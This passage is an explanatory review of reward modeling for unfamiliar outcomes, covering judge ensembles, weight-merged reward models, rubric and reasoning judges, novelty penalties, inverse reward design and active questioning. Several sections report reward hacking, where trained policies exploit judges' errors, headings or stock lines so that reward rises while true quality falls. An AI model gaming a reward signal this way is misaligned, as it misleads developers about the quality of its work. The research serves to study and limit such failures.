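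Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee that doesn't assume bell-curve tails. Developers estimate the variance of the ensemble's error on answers of known quality, then add an allowance for having limited data. Even on math problems with an answer key, the guarantee was valid but uninformative. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of attempts the allowance was about 0.61, so in all 855 settings the bound was the largest error that the scale permits. A useful bound would have required about 100,000 pairs.

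### Panels from different companies

The ensembles so far mostly combined small models, many of which started from the same model. A developer could instead combine judgments from different companies' large language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine such models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges already reached 90% of that figure, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above about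 2.6.

On RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the best single judge, because a developer would need correct answers to identify it. But Kohli also weighted the judges by their accuracy, which requires correct answers too, and this hardly improved on a simple majority.

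All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Human labelers disagreed on some of these pairs, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be defensible. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

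Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 on average when they came from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, reducing the panel's worth to 1.94.

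Kohli measured these correlations on fixed test items, not on answers that a policy had found by searching for high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which four language models from different families judged a policy's solutions to school math problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. It was smoother than the reward from one judge, and the policy's accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the panel easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed and came from unrelated developers.

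### Merging several models into one

An ensemble of five reward models costs about five times as much to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, propose a cheaper version, which averages the models' weights instead of their scores. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the weights of M reward models, the merged model has weights

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M,

and costs no more to run than one of them. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. It works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly close to it. Ramé and colleagues checked that a mixture of two such models was at least as accurate as one would expect from their separate accuracies.

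"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested its method on summaries, using preference labels from a large language model. In 79.4% of comparisons, that model preferred summaries from a policy trained on six merged reward models to those from a policy trained on the best single one. Because the same model had supplied the training labels, its own errors wouldn't show up in this result, and the result of Coste and colleagues has the same limitation. Merging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but didn't raise the peak quality.

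Merging also treats errors differently than averaging scores does. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many models' scores scales the feature's influence by p, while averaging the weights of both layers scales it by p². A quirk that appears in 20% of runs is therefore scaled by 0.2 in an ensemble but by only 0.04 in a merged model. Separate runs memorize wrong labels in different ways, so this may be why merged models were less influenced by them than ensembles were when the researchers swapped a quarter of the labels.

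A feature that every run learns has p = 1, and p² is also 1, so merging doesn't reduce shared errors. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relied mainly on the length of a summary, the merged model probably would too. A merged model also gives only one score, so developers can't use differences between scores as a warning. Merging requires a common pretrained network, so it can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

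In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into a single network. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of its layers. One expert processes every input, and a router selects a few of the others for each token. After training, they merge the experts back into an ordinary reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, the versions with four or six selected experts generally earned higher gold scores than four-model ensembles under all three combining rules. They also generally scored higher than three models merged by the method of Ramé and colleagues.

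The gold scores still declined after their peak, though much less than with a single ordinary reward model. With six selected experts, merging removed some of the protection against this decline. The gold score reached a higher peak with the merged model but then fell, while with the unmerged version it generally kept rising throughout training.

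## Reward models that reason in words from stated criteria

A generative reward model is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict, often after written reasoning. Developers can give it criteria, such as "the plan explains how to stop the release if it goes wrong". A reward model with a linear head reflects such a concern only if it affected evaluators' choices, whereas a generative model can read the criterion and may be able to apply it to a plan unlike any that people have rated.

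### How a written verdict becomes a reward

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a reward model that reads a prompt and two answers, then outputs a letter for the one it judges better. The first version gives the letter immediately, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence. The second writes out its reasoning first, then predicts the letter from the prompt, the answers and that reasoning. Because the reasoning varies between attempts, developers can collect, for example, 32 verdicts and take the majority.

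The first version is simple to train because it only has to predict the letter that evaluators chose. The second has no correct written reasoning to learn from, so Mahan and colleagues had it make several attempts at each pair. They then trained it to prefer the attempts that ended in the evaluators' choice, regardless of the reasoning that led there.

A list of criteria for judging an answer is called a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula for turning it into a reward:

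reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s₁ is the judge's score for the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. In the system that *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes for training models to write research reports, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum is divided by the total weight. A report with full marks on a criterion of weight 3 and half marks on one of weight 1 gets (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

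Criteria can apply to every prompt, like the principles in the "constitution" that Anthropic introduced in 2022 to train its models, or to a single prompt. General principles can cover cases nobody foresaw, but the judge has to work out what they imply. The judge has less to work out when the criteria are specific to a prompt, but someone has to know beforehand what matters in that case. Shan and Shao report that the developers of four leading Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, use rubric-like criteria.

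### Why words might extend further than a fitted score

A judge can apply a stated criterion, such as that people should be able to reverse a plan's effects, to a plan about insects even if no evaluator has rated one. Its pretraining text included material on invasive species, so it can write that a gene spreading through a wild population is hard to recall, and give the plan a lower score. A linear-head model built on the same network was pretrained on the same text, but its head can use what the network learned only along the direction fitted to people's choices between familiar outcomes.

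Applying a principle to a strange case is also a learned judgment. Suppose the plan includes a second gene that would switch off the first. The reward model has to assess whether the second gene makes the release reversible, and no evaluator has labeled such a case. Written reasoning lets people check the judgment, but only if they know enough about insects to spot a mistake. The criterion doesn't help if the pretraining data contained nothing relevant to the consequences.

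A rubric also leaves things out, as any contract does and as with the robot and the vase. If no criterion mentions pollinators, a plan loses no reward for harming them. And in a weighted sum, less important criteria can offset the most important one. If reversibility has a weight of 3, a budget 2 and a timetable 1, a reversible plan with no budget or timetable gets the same reward as an irreversible plan with both.

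Giving the verdict in words probably adds little by itself. Razin and colleagues tested generative models without reasoning, and these did about as well as linear heads on most unfamiliar pairs. Any large advantage would have to come from the reasoning or the criteria.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Mahan and colleagues tested judges built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Before any training as a judge, reasoning raised the model's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs from 52.3% to 67.8%. After training on UltraFeedback, the linear-head model and the best generative models all scored about 73% or 74% on new pairs from the same collection, so reasoning had no advantage there.

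Reasoning judges did have an advantage on RewardBench, which none of the models had trained on. The best one got 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a trained judge that answered directly and 77.8% for the untrained model with reasoning. The advantage was largest on safety, where the reasoning judge got 91.0% and the best linear-head alternative got 81.8%.

The contrast was sharper after training on problems in math, code and logic. The linear-head model got about 94% on familiar pairs but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The reasoning judge got 90.2% on the familiar pairs and 87.2% on the reasoning pairs. On the rest of RewardBench it got 75.0%, down from 78.0% before training.

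The source of the reasoning also affected how well the judge handled new tasks. In one variation, the judge learned from reasoning written by a model that had been told the right verdict. This judge was just as accurate on familiar pairs but did worse on RewardBench than the untrained model. Mahan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a style of reasoning unlike its own and could not reproduce that style on new tasks.

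DeepSeek tested a more flexible design in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its 27-billion-parameter judge writes its own principles for each case, critiques the answers using those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers compared it with a linear-head model built on the same language model and trained on compatible data.

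| Judge | RewardBench | Crowd preferences | Checkable correctness | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Generative, one verdict | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Generative, 32 verdicts | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Generative, best 16 of 32 verdicts | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

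When the generative judge gives only one verdict, its average lead is just 1.3 points, and it was clearly worse at picking correct answers to problems that a program can check. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the researchers gave it a reference answer to compare against. Without one, it often could not work out whether an answer was right, and nobody has a reference answer for a gene release.

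The result in the last row of the table depends on a second reward model, which picks the critiques most likely to lead to correct verdicts. That second model outputs a single fitted number, so the best version of the judge still relies on the kind of score it was meant to improve on.

More reasoning did not always help. On a sample of 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, got 95.6% on reasoning pairs but 73.3% on safety pairs. The 27-billion-parameter judge got 88.0% on the safety pairs in the full set. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that a model's ability to judge math and code closely tracks its ability to solve such problems. Judges should therefore improve as language models do, at least in subjects where the models can work out the answer.

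### Whether the criteria help

Liu and colleagues also tested whether principles help judges that had not been trained to write them. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, a Gemma judge scored 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with a selected set. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% under the same conditions. The selected principles were those that had led GPT-4o to the known right verdict. Good criteria evidently help, but finding them this way requires already knowing the right verdict.

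Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with 4 billion parameters averaged 56.5% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3% with a rubric it had generated itself. On the original RewardBench, its average fell from 78.7% to 71.7%.

One remedy is to learn the criteria from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric for each research question. Research agents trained with these rubrics as the reward did better than agents trained with general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. This is good evidence that specific criteria help on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the rubric-writing model has to extrapolate from the preferences it learned, much as a reward model does.

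Measured gains from rubric rewards have been modest. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria like exam questions, some of which measure a student's ability better than others. Its method replaces the fixed weights with an estimate of the quality that would best explain all the verdicts together. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method scored 1.7 points higher across four benchmarks than a standard reinforcement learning method.

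In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), training on rubric scores raised a policy's average score on held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The answers also became a third shorter, so the policy did not raise its scores by padding them. But rubric scores were both the reward and the measure of success, so the result shows only that the policy got better at meeting the criteria. Its answers may not have improved in other ways.

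Even a sensible criterion fails if the judge gives an answer credit for things it doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that judges can give an answer a high score on a criterion when it lacks the information the criterion requires. The credit persisted after the researchers removed that information from answers that had contained it. A gene-release plan, for example, might get credit for explaining how to stop the release because it has a section with that title. Training compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so unearned credit can lift a below-average answer above the average, and the policy then learns to write more like it. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge's errors, as the policies in *Rubric Dropout* seem to have done.

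### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If a judge relies on reasoning to handle new cases, that reasoning has to be sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares judging with mathematics. Models very rarely reach the right answer to a math problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. But a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, and models often made the right choice while giving a flawed critique.

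In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mainly at Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often judges give the reasons that people give. They used NVIDIA's collection, whose evaluators had explained their preferences. They split each explanation into separate points and counted how many a judge also made. They tested 19 language models, and the best made only about 40% of the human points.

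In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred the second answer, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the name. OpenAI's o3 identified both problems. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it made none of the expert's four points. Instead, it credited the answer for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its emoji. The two models chose the better answer about equally often across the whole test, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them. A model that credits an answer for such a heading might also credit a plan for stating that it is reversible.

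The researchers then trained a judge with the reward

score for matching human reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if not),

which gives nothing for a lucky guess. The judge got 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on another difficult benchmark, JudgeBench. These figures are 3 and 7 points higher than with training on verdicts alone. The share of human reasons it recovered rose from 25% to 37%, and a policy trained on its verdicts improved at creative writing by 7%.

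This is some of the strongest evidence for judges that reason in words, because the gains appeared both on fixed tests and in training. But the method needs evaluators who know the relevant reasons. If evaluators overlook how a gene might spread to a related species, they will leave it out of their written reasons, and the judge will get no reward for mentioning it.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

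A judge that does better on a fixed test may still be a worse source of reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this with creative writing. They took pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as better. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 such pairs to serve as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

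The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 more pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the judge that reasoned before answering matched the gold judge's labels more often than the one that answered directly. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

Next, the researchers used the judges to train policies with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the small judge picked one, and the policy learned from the choice by direct preference optimization. The policy kept writing new pairs as it learned. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

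The table shows how much higher a policy's best rating was when its judge answered directly.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
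| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 126 points over all eight. The interval excludes zero in five of them. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, losing 130 points on average by the end of training compared with 60 for the others. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.)

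Raychev and colleagues found the same thing when they compared copies of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved during its training. The copy from step 300 was more accurate than the copy from step 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier copy trained the better policy.

Suppose that in 4 of 100 test pairs, the worse story opens with a stock line. One judge gets only those four pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 96%. Another gets 12 of the ordinary pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 88%. If a policy learns to use the stock line and such pairs grow to half of the total, the first judge's accuracy drops to 50% and the second's rises to 94%. The first judge also makes the same mistake every time, so training keeps pushing the policy toward the stock line. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the general problem as a reward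 model having to extrapolate instead of interpolate as the policy changes.

The direct judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore compared two training methods as well as two formats, and it doesn't show that reasoning itself makes judges worse. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that rewarding only the final verdict may have taught the reasoning judges arguments that worked on human-written stories but not on the policy's, but their data do not test this.

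The gold judge is also a learned model that answers directly, so it and the smaller direct judges may share biases that have little to do with good writing. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy opened with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated them above those from the reasoning judge's policy. The study covers one family of models and one kind of writing, with a single training run for each combination.

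The comparison of formats has less effect on the finding that larger judges help. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters produced a peak rating of 1,719, while one with 4 billion produced 1,488. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

To find the best source of reward, a developer therefore has to train policies with several judges and compare the policies' outputs. People could compare stories by reading them, but to compare gene-release plans they would first need to know which plans turned out well.

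## What can be done when an outcome is unfamiliar

When a reward model's score is probably unreliable, a system can avoid the outcome or get better evidence of what people want. Avoiding the outcome requires no new human judgments, but the system then misses good surprises such as Move 37.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Pessimism means lowering an outcome's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Ensemble penalties do this by comparing several reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) get a penalty from just one reward model.

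Their method, called caution, reverses a technique known as curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly. They take the numbers that a frozen reward model computes at its tenth layer and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The predictor learns only from typical answers, in this case ones that a small Llama model wrote to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math questions. It should then do well on typical answers and badly on strange ones. The adjusted score is

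score − λ × ‖predicted numbers − actual numbers‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires no human judgments.

Yu and colleagues then ran best-of-n searches on new GSM8K problems, on harder math problems (MATH-500) and on reasoning tasks from outside math (BigBench-Hard). Each cell of the table shows the best accuracy for any n, followed by the accuracy for n = 512.

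| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from searching harder, even on tasks unlike those the predictor was trained on. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer gave the best results. That is a good fallback when the score is useless, but it can't select an answer that is better because it is unusual.

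Some of the improvement also seems to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. For a problem about laundry, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was wrong and had no marker. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers are correct but some ignore the format, so the penalty helps by filtering those out.

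The predictor can be too good. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's numbers about twice as closely as simpler ones, but accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. A very good predictor also does well on strange answers, so its errors no longer distinguish them from familiar ones.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. They assume that an answer's true value depends only on familiar features and that the reward model makes errors only about unfamiliar ones, so penalizing unfamiliar features ignores nothing that affects the true value. The first assumption may fail for a gene release, whose effect on wild insects is unfamiliar and may matter more than anything else in the plan.

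A novelty penalty also does little if all the options are equally novel. Subtracting 2 from the score of every gene-release plan leaves their order unchanged. The penalty changes the choice only if the options include something familiar, such as crop rotation or advice not to release anything.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize, and the shortest route goes through it.

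The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward function that leads to good behavior on her training maps. Let w be a candidate for the true reward function, written as a list of weights on features such as steps on grass. Let φ be the average amount of each feature in the behavior that Alice's stated reward produces on those maps. Then

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability of w, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. One of the paper's approximations treats the stated reward as if Alice had demonstrated the resulting behavior β times.

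No training map contains lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every reward function Alice could have written, and the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the reward she stated does not change the probabilities for the lava weight. Her not mentioning lava is not evidence that she is indifferent to it.

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 4 steps, one of them over lava, and a detour takes 8. The lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10.

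| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Maximizing the average reward over plausible reward functions sends the robot through the lava, because the functions that reward crossing lava cancel out those that penalize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead maximize the worst-case reward over a sample of these functions, so the robot takes the detour.

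In tests of the method, 5% of the squares on the new maps were lava, and robots using it avoided lava much more reliably than robots that followed the stated reward literally. The method still worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and had no feature for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier labeled some lava squares as targets before the robot considered any reward function. The Bayesian linear head also can't detect differences that its representation leaves out.

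A robot that plans to avoid risk would walk around unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance, and a possible large gain raises the variance just as a possible large loss does.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards are meaningful. If one option is fixed at zero under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose it over any alternative that even one candidate ranks below it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results when the reference was the robot's typical behavior on the training maps, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For a gene release, the obvious reference is to release nothing. But if a new pest is destroying the crops, doing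 nothing may also lead to an unfamiliar outcome.

The paper assumes that rewards are linear and that the prior includes a reward close to the true one. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving the problem. A single question about lava would let the robot avoid it and still collect the gold.

### Finding rival valuations and asking which is right

A question is useful if the plausible valuations imply different answers to it. Training normally produces only one valuation, so developers first have to find the others. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to do this for classifiers. Suppose every training photo shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background, and the label of one photo of a cow in a desert would show which rule is correct.

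The network has two or more heads, each of which must classify the training photos correctly. The heads also make predictions for unlabeled photos of the new kind, and training reduces the mutual information between those predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If the new photos contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, the animal rule and the background rule have a mutual information of 0. Two heads that always agree have a mutual information of 0.69, as do two that always disagree, so the method doesn't simply reward disagreement.

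People then label the few photos on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds, where every training photo showed a waterbird on water or a land bird on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, their method was 82.4% accurate and an ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate. Using labels to pick the better member of the ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both members relied on the background. Asking people to choose between reward models is likewise of little use if none of the models values the outcome correctly.

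The method needs unlabeled examples of the new cases, and its results depend on the mix of those examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio as the share of examples on which a misleading rule agrees with the correct one. If the ratio is still 90% in the new photos, the animal rule and the background rule have a mutual information of 0.37, so training will favor another pair of rules if it can find one. The method's advantage can also disappear when the training data contain some exceptions to the misleading rule. On photos of celebrities, Lee and colleagues got 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group, while the best earlier method reached 81.1% if developers had labels for every group for tuning.

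In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to rewards. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. Their algorithm used unlabeled images from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, which matched the two goals. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and chose the function that rewarded getting the coin.

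| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the candidate that the person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person clearly helped, although the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Averaging the candidates also helped, because an agent can collect the coin and then continue to the right. It would help less if the two goals conflicted. The algorithm is proprietary to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily check how often it finds the correct candidate in other settings.

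The person's choice in CoinRun was easy because the right answer was visible in the picture. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) discusses changes that make the concept itself ambiguous. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart accompanied everything else they meant by death. Heart surgery then made it possible for a patient to survive a stopped heart. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues want a system to extend such a concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. A system can show people cases where the old features no longer occur together, but people may need to think hard before they can say which features matter.

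### Choosing what people rate

Developers can also look for informative questions without building explicit rivals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes choosing the pair of answers whose difference in scores has the highest variance, given the ratings so far. In the earlier example with 100 slug comparisons, one more would reduce the variance for a difference in orderliness only from 1/101 to 1/102, while one comparison of plans with different effects on insects would reduce the variance for that difference from 1 to 1/2.

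The review also suggests choosing who answers. An ecologist's comparison of two gene-release plans may be worth more than those of many general evaluators.

Active selection of comparisons has had mixed results in practice. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty as each new preference arrives. On simulated control tasks, their method needed fewer comparisons than other Bayesian methods for neural networks. With language models, Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing active and random selection with equal labeling budgets. This is probably because answers drawn from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so a random sample of them is informative. Active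 selection should help more when informative cases are very rare, as with the mazes, where only 1 in 100,000 separated the cheese from the corner.

If developers already know which feature to vary, varying it in the training cases is sometimes enough, and they don't need an algorithm to find it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

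People may also overlook the feature that a question is meant to test. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models how much attention a person pays to each feature when showing a robot what to do. If the person pays no attention to a feature, their demonstrations are equally likely whatever weight it has, so the robot can't learn that weight from them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses comparisons based on a diagnosis of which features the person neglected, and adds an explanation that directs their attention to those features. In simulations and a user study, this method recovered the true reward faster than standard active learning. The experiments covered tabletop tasks with a few known features, and mistakes in the diagnosis carry over into the questions. The robot also won't ask about a feature that nobody has listed, such as the effect on pollinators.

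### Reweighting old ratings and collecting new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even unlimited ratings of the starting policy's answers may not make a reward model accurate on the answers the policy writes later. Suppose quality rises with length up to 5 paragraphs and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line slopes upward if the starting policy writes 1 to 4 paragraphs, but downward once the policy writes 6 to 9, and more ratings of the short answers would only confirm the upward slope.

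Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow. Here the right value is the reward function that best fits the current policy's answers, so the ordinary estimate is inconsistent. This happens because the model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, the same reward function would fit best everywhere.

Importance weighting is the standard correction. It multiplies the loss for each rated pair by

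(P_new(a⁺) / P_old(a⁺)) × (P_new(a⁻) / P_old(a⁻)),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers, and P_old and P_new are their probabilities under the starting policy and the current one. If each answer has become 10 times likelier, the pair counts 100 times as much. The few long answers in the old data then dominate the fit, and the line slopes downward.

Reweighting old ratings works only if the old answers overlap with the new ones. The overlap can be incomplete in practice, even though a language model gives every possible answer some probability. An answer with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear among the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used, and no weight can make up for a missing rating. Their bound on the error also grows in proportion to the largest weight. Keeping the bound the same when that weight rises from 1 to 10 takes roughly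 100 times as many pairs.

The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers from the policy and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 73.6% of these comparisons, up from 62.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning. On chatbot requests, the win rate for a policy of the same size rose from 21.3% to 24.5%. The extra training increased the running time by about a fifth.

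It is doubtful how much of this came from the weights. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each one at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. As a result, no pair could count more than 1.0023 times as much as normal, and a pair that had become 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely still counted about 79% as much. They acknowledge that flattening the weights brings back some bias. In a single run of each variant, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving only the KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. None of the variants retrained the reward model with equal weights, so even the last 4 points may not be due to the weighting.

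New ratings of the current policy's answers solve the overlap problem directly, and they corrected exploited reward models in the Atari experiments. They cost more, and developers have to keep collecting them because a policy can overoptimize each updated reward model too. The ratings worked in Atari because people could see what had happened in a clip, but people can't see what a written plan would lead to by reading it.

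### When asking is better than refusing

Whether to refuse unfamiliar plans or ask people about them depends on how often people would be right. Suppose one in five of the unfamiliar plans that a search finds is good and worth 10, and the others are bad and worth −10. Refusing them all gives 0 and accepting them all gives an average of −6. If evaluators judge each plan correctly with probability p, accepting the plans they approve gives an average of

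0.2 × 10 × p − 0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) = 10p − 8.

Even if there is no penalty for asking evaluators, asking is better than refusing only if they are right more than 80% of the time. If a bad plan is worth −1,000, they have to be right more than 99.75% of the time.

The system also has to detect that a plan is unfamiliar. It might miss half of the unfamiliar plans and accept them. Even if evaluators judge the other half perfectly, the average in the original example is then (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Refusing the detected plans instead gives an average of −3, so asking evaluators recovers only a little of the loss.

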